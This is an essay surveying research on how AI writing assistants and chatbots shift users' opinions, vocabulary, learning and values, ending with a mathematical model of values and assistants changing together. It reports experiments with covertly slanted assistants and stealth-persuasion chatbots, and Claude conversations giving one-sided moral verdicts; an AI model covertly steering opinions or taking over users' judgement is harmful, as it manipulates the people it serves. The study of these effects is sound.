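In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words by pressing a key. For about half of these people, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and for the rest that it is bad.

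Sentences by people with an assistant were about twice as likely to support the assistant's position as sentences by people without one. Yet people with an assistant wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions about as far in the other direction, and both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation.

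Few people noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. Ten percent of those who already agreed with the slant said the suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30 percent of those who disagreed with it.

The experiment covered one fairly mild topic, and the team did not ask for people's opinions beforehand. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues improved on both points in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes the work in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, on the psychology news site PsyPost. In the first of two experiments, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and others read a list of its arguments before writing alone. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty,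 voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier.

In the first experiment, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect. In the second experiment, people with an assistant moved towards its position and the comparison group did not. About three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

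In the first experiment, even the roughly 30 percent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words shifted toward the assistant's position. This group was self-selected, which usually makes a result hard to trust. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true in the first experiment, the people who accepted none probably started out further from the assistant's position, and their real shift may have been larger than it looked.

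This test is larger and better designed than the 2023 experiment, but four of its six authors worked on both, so an independent replication would add more evidence.

### What happens during the pause

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the suggestions work. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played back a recording of each session and asked what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment.

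People normally pause while writing to search their memory for something to say. In these sessions, a suggestion interrupted the search within a second or two. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." The writers then judged whether they agreed with the suggestion, which was easier than coming up with an idea. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant.

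The records of the 2023 sessions fit these accounts. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. On average, participants took 31 percent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, probably because they spent much of the time reading suggestions. They felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything, although they could not control which ideas the assistant suggested.

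Williams-Ceci mentions three possible reasons why this changes attitudes. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, they may infer their opinions from it, or the assistant's points may simply be fresh in their minds. The third explanation best fits the shift among people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions, because they had not written any of its sentences. If it is correct, much of the shift might fade once people remember other considerations, which would make it more like the effect of having just read one side of a debate than a lasting change of values.

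### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The co-writing experiments measured only short-term effects. The best evidence on longer use comes from conversations with chatbots. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that could search the web, write code and take voice commands, and recruited 3,160 registered voters who had used it for a month. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

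Attitudes to basic income moved by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. Other participants used an ordinary version for the eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Their attitudes moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

People with the hidden version rarely discussed basic income with it, even though the researchers added economics stories and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Forty percent never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. People it was meant to persuade to support the policy averaged three such conversations, and people it was meant to persuade to oppose the policy averaged fewer than two. So the experiment is good evidence that a chatbot has trouble changing people's minds about a subject they rarely bring up. It is much weaker evidence about people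 who use an assistant every week to write about politics, because they bring up the subject each time.

In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either praised it or gave a balanced account. The praise made people 0.17 standard deviations more favourable to social media at first and 0.10 three weeks later. So more than half of the effect may have lasted three weeks, although both figures have wide margins of error.

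### Warnings and labels

In the co-writing experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the AI's slant before they wrote and told others afterwards, but their attitudes shifted as much as those of participants who weren't told. Mor Naaman, who worked on both experiments, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

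Warnings do seem to make people harder to persuade in conversations with chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident, can be instructed to persuade, and may present only one side. Their opinions moved about half as far as those of people who weren't warned. Saying which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference, and the warning did not noticeably reduce general trust in AI. A stronger message may reduce it, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who came to see a chatbot as politically biased found it less convincing and also trusted AI chatbots less.

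The difference may come from what people think they are judging. In a conversation, the chatbot's argument belongs to someone else, and a warning gives people a reason to resist it. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed judged each suggestion by whether they agreed with it. A warning about bias is little help to someone who checks each sentence separately and finds nothing wrong, since the bias lies in which sentences the assistant suggests. The two sets of experiments also differed in their topics and the wording of their warnings, so a direct test would have to give the same warning to people writing with an assistant and people talking to one.

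Explaining how an assistant works may even lead people to leave more errors in their writing. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant designed to make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes. Those who had watched a video about how the system worked understood it better than those who had learned only how to use it, but their letters contained more errors. They may have trusted the assistant more because they felt they understood it. The sample is small, and noticing a spelling mistake is a different task from noticing a slant.

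In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) tried a label that described the assistant's values. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, and charted its answers, such as how important it rated family, work and religion. Then 149 people from India and the United States wrote two short pieces with the assistant, on subjects such as their favourite food or festival.

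People who saw the chart first took 24 percent of their text from the assistant, compared with 36 percent for people who did not see it. Their essays were also less alike. But in two other groups, who saw the chart after answering the 15 questions themselves, the reduction was too small to be clear.

The only group that clearly relied less on the assistant may simply have been less tired when it started writing. Every other group, including the people who never saw the chart, had first answered the 15 questions. The fairest comparison is among people who answered the questions, and for them, seeing the AI's chart had no clear effect on reliance. The experiment also did not test whether the label protected anyone's values, since it measured how much people borrowed and how similar their essays were.

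### Western styles in Indian essays

Gao and colleagues adapted their writing tasks from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha. In that experiment, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about food, festivals and famous people, either alone or with AI suggestions. The suggestions made the two groups' essays more alike, mainly by making the Indian essays more like the American ones. The assistant suggested pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. When an Indian participant typed "S" to begin the actor Shah Rukh Khan's name, it might suggest Shaquille O'Neal, an American basketball player. Even essays about Indian customs tended to describe them as an outsider might, with less of the detail that someone who grew up with them would include.

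Indian participants also use more of what an assistant offers. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, Indian participants took 44 percent of their text from the assistant, compared with 18 percent for Americans, even though the assistant represented Indian culture less well than American culture.

This is a change of style and, to some extent, content. Someone who accepts a bland sentence about "enjoying traditional foods and spending time with family" at Diwali may celebrate as before and care about it just as much. But the essay loses detail that might have helped a reader understand why the festival matters. If enough people write this way, a grandchild or a stranger who reads about Diwali will learn less about what people value in it.

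### How writers look to their readers

The same problem affects political opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write a paragraph about each of three political proposals. One of three leading AI models then wrote another version based on the person's own paragraph, a few bullet points, or only a rating of how much they agreed with the proposal. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their view. Other people read the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved, and judged the writers' opinions, personality and background.

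Writers edited the AI version 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63 percent of the time. The table shows how their readers' impressions changed in the main study, which had 1,501 writers and 10,017 readers.

| How the writer or paragraph seemed to readers | Change with AI, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 |
| More optimistic | +9.6 |
| More confident | +7.8 |
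| More extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Angrier | −3.7 |

Writers also seemed richer and better educated. The differences between them shrank, partly because the AI changed how hesitant writers came across much more than how confident ones did. All three models had similar effects. The changes were smaller, but still present, when the AI only had to improve a finished paragraph.

Most writers said they did not want AI to make their opinions look more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that did so. Telling them about the problem had no clear effect on how often they edited the text or preferred the AI version. Röttger and colleagues had more success generating several versions and picking the one that a separate model predicted would best preserve the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration by about half but also removed some of the clarity and confidence that writers liked. They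 then preferred the AI version 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent.

The distortion affected what readers did. In a game with real money, readers could give up to 20 pence to a paragraph's writer, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. They gave about 1.6 pence more to writers who had used AI. AI-assisted paragraphs also changed readers' opinions slightly more than paragraphs people had written alone. Both effects were larger where AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer.

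None of these studies measured whether the writers' own opinions changed, but readers could be misled even if those opinions stayed the same. Goody and Watt thought that people acquire values mostly from one another, and part of that process is noticing what others seem to care about and how strongly. A town council that receives a hundred confident, articulate letters about a new road may conclude that its residents feel more strongly than they do. Residents who read the letters may conclude the same about their neighbours, and some may come to hold their own views more strongly as a result.

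### Plato's complaint in the classroom

In Plato's story, King Thamus warned that people who rely on writing would stop using their memory and overestimate their own wisdom. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, makes a similar claim about AI. The researchers recruited 54 people from universities around Boston to write short essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while caps recorded electrical activity from their scalps.

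The recordings showed the strongest connections between brain regions in people who wrote unaided and the weakest in people who used ChatGPT. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people who had used ChatGPT had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which the groups swapped. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote unaided, and their brain connections were weaker than those of people who had written unaided all along. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt".

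Milan Stankovic and colleagues published a comment questioning the paper's small sample, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reporting of results. The education researchers Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone pointed out that the unaided writers had practised writing unaided three times, while the ChatGPT users were doing it for the first time. The difference between the groups may therefore come from the ChatGPT users' lack of practice rather than from lasting harm.

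The finding that participants had trouble quoting their essays is easier to believe, but it has an ordinary explanation. People remember sentences they have worked on better than sentences written for them. They would also have trouble quoting an essay a friend had written, so the finding doesn't show that AI damaged their memory. A weaker brain signal could also mean that the task had become easier, as with the weaker response to faces in people who can read.

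A school trial gives stronger evidence because it measured what students could do. For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues worked with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute mathematics lessons, students practised problems with their usual books and notes, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that withheld answers and gave hints prepared with teachers. They then sat an exam without any help.

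The plain chatbot raised practice marks by 48 percent, but its users did 17 percent worse in the exam than students who had practised with books. The version with hints raised practice marks by 127 percent, and its users did about as well in the exam as the book group. Students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, which is close to what Thamus warned about false wisdom.

The trial shows that students failed to gain a skill, which is different from losing one. An adult who has written reports for twenty years and starts leaving them to an assistant might lose the skill slowly, or hardly at all, and a few lessons with teenagers cannot show which. The chatbot was also an early one that often got the problems wrong. Later models are far better at mathematics, but students can copy correct answers just as easily as wrong ones.

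Other designs have done better than ordinary teaching. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues found that Harvard physics students learned more in less time from a carefully designed AI tutor than from a good class. David Krakauer distinguishes tools that leave people with a skill from tools that don't. Two versions of the same chatbot can fall on different sides of this distinction, depending on whether the student still has to do the work.

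### Whether anyone's values changed

In experiments, using AI has changed people's attitudes, writing styles and learning. Changes in their values are harder to assess, because nearly all the questions researchers asked mix values with beliefs.

In one exchange that Science News describes, for example, the assistant completed a participant's sentence by saying that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who had never considered that argument might move half a point towards abolition and still care as much as before about mercy, justice and the law. They would have gained a new belief, which is the second explanation of why Rosa changed how she paid her workers. If they already knew the argument and the suggestion only made it more prominent, the shift would be closer to the third explanation, a change in how much weight each value gets.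 But if that change lasted only an afternoon, it would hardly count as a change in what the person values.

A few of the questions come closer. One of Orchinik and Rand's 15 is whether the country would have fewer problems with more emphasis on traditional family ties. American survey researchers have long used that question to measure moral traditionalism, although it is worded as a claim about consequences. Velez and colleagues asked whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on, which is close to a principle, but combined the answers with those to two questions about basic income as a policy. If the open conversation changed people's views on the policy but not on the principle, it would have changed their beliefs about how to pursue a value they already held.

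Writing with an assistant might also affect people's reasoning norms. Bhat and colleagues found that writers began asking whether they agreed with the assistant instead of what they thought themselves. Someone who does this for years might come to treat "I can't see anything wrong with it" as a good enough reason to hold an opinion, even when writing without the assistant. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could ask long-term users and people new to AI to write unaided, and record whether they look for objections before settling on a view.

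To detect a change in values, researchers could have people write about the death penalty once a week for several months with an assistant that repeatedly stressed the importance of mercy. Other people would write about it just as often, either alone or with an assistant that stressed what victims deserve. A month after the last session, the researchers would ask everyone about subjects that had not come up, such as how a school should punish a pupil who steals, and would state all the relevant facts in each question. If the first group had become more lenient only about the death penalty, the assistant would have changed their attitude to that issue. If they had also become more lenient towards the pupil, it would have changed something more general, most likely how much they value mercy. The researchers would need to ask each question several times, because many of the people who seemed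 more lenient might have answered differently a week later anyway.

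## What records of everyday AI use show

The longest of the experiments with AI assistants ran for eight weeks, and the researchers chose the subject. Outside experiments, people decide what to ask an assistant and how often. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from more than 900 million weekly users in February.

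Some assistants now carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December 2026, announced that ordinary paying subscribers worldwide could use its personal agents, called dots, which work across a person's apps. A dot can detect a price drop on a television its user bought and, with the user's approval, start a refund request. It can also look for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. A user who sees only the apartments the agent picked may never learn which ones it ruled out, or whether it was right about what they care about.

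### Asking Claude who is right

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has studied how often people hand over judgements of this kind. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers call people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects.

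*Value judgement distortion* means that someone judges by standards that are not really their own. In Anthropic's example, a person thinking of quitting a job starts to give more weight to titles and pay than to the creative work they actually value. This resembles the third explanation of Rosa's change, in which she weighs her values differently, but adds that the new weights are not truly the person's own.

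A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For value judgements, "mild" meant the user occasionally asked for the assistant's opinion, and "moderate" meant the user regularly relied on it to say what was right or wrong. "Severe" meant the user systematically left moral judgement to it, for instance by trusting nobody else's ethical guidance. The larger model also wrote summaries, which software sorted into groups so the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

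The table gives the approximate rates that Anthropic published.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 2 percent of conversations had at least a mild potential to distort value judgements. Few had severe potential, but at the same rate a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such conversations daily. The rates also depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, which made up about 40 percent of all conversations.

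In one pattern, a user describes trouble with a partner and asks who is in the wrong. The assistant calls the partner manipulative and tells the user to leave, without asking what the user wants from the relationship. The user accepts this and returns with another question. Users had asked for a verdict in nearly all the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, and they seldom argued with it.

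These users' values may not have changed. Someone who comes to see a partner as manipulative has partly formed a new belief about the partner, and may leave because they have always valued honesty. People also ask friends and priests who is right. The ratings measure how much of the judging a user left to Claude, but not whether Claude's verdict differed from the one the user would have reached alone.

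Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as users who sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent, but none of distorted value judgements. They warn that their method may have missed some, because it depends on users recognising the harm in the same conversation. Lasting changes are even harder to detect this way. People regret a decision when it conflicts with values they still hold, so someone whose values had changed permanently might have nothing to regret. Most of the users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs went on believing them.

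### Ratings and a rising trend

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got a larger share of thumbs up than average in all three categories. Ratings were below average when users showed signs that their value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but this is partly because regret was counted as one of the signs.

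High ratings could be a problem because developers use people's preferences to train assistants. To see what such training might encourage, the researchers tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. They gave Claude a set of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, then used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. The replies it picked were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random. On this test, training would neither increase nor reduce an assistant's tendency to take over its users' judgement.

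The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain the increase. New versions of Claude came out shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase took months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in an assistant.

The share may also have risen because people had fewer other things to complain about. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 rated conversations have this potential and 400 are complaints about wrong answers. If a better model eliminates those complaints, 600 rated conversations remain, and the 50 make up 8.3 percent of them instead of 5 percent, even though nobody relies on the assistant more than before.

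### Do model updates narrow what people talk about?

An assistant could also make its users more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens through a feedback loop. Suppose many users lean slightly towards an opinion. A company trains a model on what they write, and the model repeats the opinion to them. They take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, although they are partly hearing their own views. The next model then learns from more one-sided messages. In the paper's simulations, 100 people played by AI converged on extreme opinions as they kept consulting a shared adviser.

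Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They used a language model to extract the concepts users mentioned, then arranged these in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen concepts tend to be. It runs from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated.

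During the year, the website switched to newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several times, and the researchers had the data to test three of these switches. If the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster, or rise more slowly, after a switch to a model trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches, although one result depended on how the researchers measured diversity. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures suggested less diversity after updates, but only two of the declines were clear.

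A change in trend at an update is consistent with the loop, but it could have other causes. A new version may be better at some tasks and less likely to discuss religion, which would change how people use it even if it had learned nothing from earlier users. Something else may have changed around the same dates, and with only three updates tested, coincidence is hard to rule out. Over the whole year, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

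Diversity of concepts also differs from diversity of values, since people who disagree completely about abortion may mention the same concepts, and people may share values but ask about different things. An AI company could improve on the test by giving each new version to a random half of its users first, and asking both halves for their views on moral questions as well as recording what they bring up.

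### Words that spread from chatbots

The clearest sign that people pick something up from chatbots is in their vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used the word "delve" unusually often. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined word use in podcasts, and the study has since been extended to 824,634 largely unscripted episodes up to April 2026. The researchers estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" without ChatGPT from the combined use of other words whose frequency had followed a similar course before its release. A little over a year after the release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than they estimated it would have been.

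Later its use fell below the expected level, after people began to recognise it as a chatbot word and newer models began using it less. Use of other words common in chatbot writing, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained elevated. Anderson and Galpin (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, also found a moderate rise in such words in unscripted podcasts, but left open whether AI had caused it.

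Yakura and colleagues tested the effect directly. They had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". Afterwards, people described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

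Written language has changed too. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) found that words favoured by an OpenAI model became more common in news writing in 26 of the languages. Across all 34, their use rose by an average of 15 percent between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while comparison words became slightly less common. This is weaker evidence about people's own language, since some journalists may have published text that AI wrote. Vocabulary can also shift because topics change. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports changes in the use of 13 percent of the vocabulary it examined, some of them because scientists had moved to new subjects.

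People can adopt a new word without changing their values, so someone who starts saying "meticulous" may care no more about accuracy than before. But a few of the favoured words express approval. Juzek found that the model overused words for "innovative" in 18 languages and for "importance" in 20. If writers call more things innovative, readers may conclude that other people value novelty, or the word may come to mean less. To find out, researchers could ask people who have taken up the word, and people who have not, whether they would fund a new project or a proven one.

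The decline of "delve" may reveal more about values than its rise. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers dropped the word to avoid sounding inauthentic. If so, people who already cared about speaking in their own voice acted on that value once they noticed what was happening. But they could only do this because the word was easy to spot, and a habit of praising certain qualities would be much harder to notice.

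Reviews of scientific papers show such a habit. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied reviews from a major AI conference, 21 percent of which language models had written or heavily edited. These reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance than human reviews did, and their scores were one point higher on average. The reviewers who used AI may not share its criteria, and may have been less careful to begin with. The evidence for a new reasoning norm would be stronger if they kept applying those criteria when they reviewed papers without AI. But even if they don't, authors have to satisfy reviewers, and young researchers could learn the criteria from the reviews they receive, much as officials learned cost-benefit analysis on the job.

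### What chat records leave out

People choose how much to use an assistant, so heavy users may differ from light users for reasons unrelated to AI. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) cites a four-week chatbot study as an example. Researchers randomly assigned the kinds of chatbot and conversation, and these made no clear difference to the outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

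Records also leave out what happens outside the conversation. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone who asked Claude about a partner later talked to a sister and ignored Claude's advice. A person who seems to rely entirely on an assistant may also be asking other people.

Finally, a model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the classifying. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, two people rating at random would be that close about 63 percent of the time. The model also made some odd mistakes, such as flagging users who made the AI call *them* "Master" when the task was to find users who treated the AI as their master. Most of the conversations it rated involved other Claude models, and it may be less likely to flag a one-sided moral verdict that it would have given itself. Human raters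 can catch this only if they do not share the model's assumptions.

### The missing long-term study

No published study seems to have tracked the same AI users' values over months. Several have followed users that long but measured other things. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a panel of 12,224 Americans twice over a year about their use and views of AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year to study their well-being, and *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed people for about 14 months to see who developed unhealthy habits.

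Studies that come closer to measuring values have been much shorter. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) retested people's moral judgements after about two weeks. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long experiment with OpenAI that tracked whether people would rather confide in an AI or a person. A preference for the AI could mean that people have come to value human company less, or just that they believe the AI is a good listener.

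Measuring values over a longer period is feasible. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which found temporary shifts after short chats, used a standard questionnaire on what people consider important in life. Researchers could give the same questionnaire to several thousand people every three months for two years, along with choices like Rosa's, with all the relevant facts included. Repeating some questions within each session would show how much answers vary by chance.

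Researchers could separate the effect of AI from everything else that happens in two years by randomly giving people one of two assistants. One would answer moral questions with a verdict, and the other would first ask what matters to the user. This would not require people who have never used AI, who are becoming hard to find. If the two groups' values diverged, the difference between the assistants would be the likely cause. AI might also change both groups in the same way, and only a comparison with people who were not using it could show that.

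*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) shows that such a comparison is possible for about a month. The researchers recruited people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked a random subset from using AI assistants in their browsers. But a month may be too short for values to change back, just as a month without books would not undo the effects of learning to read. A two-year study would also lose many participants. In the Character.AI study, only 439 of the 1,182 people answered the second survey. If the people whose values changed most were the most likely to leave, a two-year study would underestimate the change.

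## Models of values and assistants changing together

Even a two-year study would be short compared with the time reading took to change a society. Nobody can yet observe people who have spent forty years with an assistant that remembers them, so some researchers write down rules for how values might change and work out the consequences. Such a model can show whether a conclusion follows from its rules and which quantities matter most, so experimenters know what to measure, but it can't show that the rules are true.

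Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, modelled a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Three things change over time for each person:

- *V* is the person's values, written as numbers.
- *E* is the set of values that would serve the person best in present conditions. It moves as technology, the economy and other people's expectations change.
- *M* is the assistant's picture of the person's values, which it builds from past interactions.

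At each step, experience closes a fraction *w* of the gap between V and E, the assistant closes a fraction *α* of the gap between V and M, and neighbours pull V towards their own average. Small random changes represent people trying things out. The assistant also updates M at each step, closing a fraction *λ* of the gap between M and V. The rates *w*, *α* and *λ* matter most here.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength" because they reason that people trust an assistant that fits them closely and so let it influence them more. They acknowledge in a footnote that the term is unusual and that α could also be called a kind of AI influence. The second name is clearer, because α measures only how strongly the assistant influences its user, and an assistant could serve its user's values perfectly with an α of zero.

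### Rosa's assistant

A single value, without neighbours or random changes, is enough to show how the model works. Suppose V is how far Rosa thinks pay should follow hours worked, and E is the balance that would work best in her village. Seasonal workers are gradually replacing her neighbours, so E moves towards paying by the hour at a speed *v* of 0.01 a week. Experience closes a tenth of the gap between V and E each week (w = 0.1).

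Without an assistant, Rosa falls further behind E until her weekly correction (0.1 × gap) equals the weekly change (0.01). The gap is then 0.1, which means her values are ten weeks out of date.

If Rosa has an assistant with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, then E, V and M all move at 0.01 a week in the long run. The assistant closes only 5 percent of its distance from Rosa each week, so it has to trail her by 0.2 to move that fast. It therefore pulls her back by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 a week. To move forward by 0.01, Rosa needs a pull of 0.05 from experience, which takes a gap of 0.5 between E and V. At 0.01 a week, that gap means her values are fifty weeks out of date.

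The general formula for the gap is v(1 + α/λ)/w, which is the paper's result with the terms rearranged. The assistant affects the gap only through the ratio of α to λ, so an assistant that pulls twice as hard leaves the gap unchanged if it also learns twice as fast.

The distance between Rosa and her assistant is v/λ, or 0.2, whatever the value of α. This is worrying because a mismatch with the assistant is the sign of trouble she is most likely to notice, and it doesn't grow when the assistant holds her back more. In the model, people use an assistant less as the mismatch grows, but with the paper's default settings, Rosa would still rely on hers about 82 percent of the time.

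An assistant that learns slowly causes a fixed delay, but if the company never updated M after the first day, Rosa's values would fall further and further behind E. Experience would pull her towards E with strength 0.1, and the assistant would pull her towards a fixed point with strength 0.2. Her values would move at w/(α + w), or one third, of the speed of E, so every three weeks she would fall another two weeks behind.

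Slow learning also delays recovery from a sudden change. If E jumps once and then stays constant, the same equations imply that Rosa would close 90 percent of the gap in a little over 20 weeks without the assistant and about 130 weeks with it.

### What the simulations found

The full simulations included the neighbours and the random changes again. By default, they ran for 10,000 steps with 1,000 people, each with 60 values, of which 40 were relevant to everyone and 20 only to the person's own community. As α increased, people's values lagged further behind E and served them less well by the model's measure. After a sudden change, recovery took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1.

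In one test, Tomašev and colleagues imposed an extreme change at step 30 and followed the population to step 150. With α at 0.1, people were badly adapted to the change at first but soon adjusted. With α at 0.5, they stayed badly adapted, and they kept using their assistants heavily because each assistant still matched its user. The researchers call this a "trust trap".

The word "trap" suggests more permanence than the mathematics supports. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that the effects of any one-off shock eventually fade, as long as people and assistants both keep learning. In this model, *value lock-in* is therefore a long delay, unless M is frozen or conditions keep changing. The basic equations also assume that the assistant pulls as hard on the values of someone who has nearly stopped using it as on those of someone who consults it all day, so the model probably overstates the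 harm to people who notice the mismatch.

Two extensions make the delay longer. In the first, the assistant also filters what people learn about the world. If half of what Rosa learns from experience reflects M instead of E, the gap grows from 0.5 to 1.2. Even if the assistant has no other influence on her (α = 0), filtering raises the gap from 0.1 to 0.4. Personal agents that choose which apartments or news stories a person sees could have this effect without arguing for anything.

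In the second extension, institutions respond to what people value, so a population that adapts slowly also slows change in its institutions. Suppose institutions close 5 percent of the gap between them and people's average values each week. With Rosa's other numbers, society would change at 67 percent of its potential speed without assistants and at 29 percent with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

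### Why people become more alike

The model also predicts that people's values can become less diverse, mainly because of social influence rather than personal assistants. Suppose that two communities live in different conditions, and that the best values for them are +1 and −1 on some scale. If conditions stay the same, each assistant's estimate of its user's values eventually becomes accurate. M then equals V, so the assistant no longer pulls on the user's values. Social influence still draws the communities together. With w at 0.1 and a social pull of 0.05, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5, half as far apart as the values that would be best for them.

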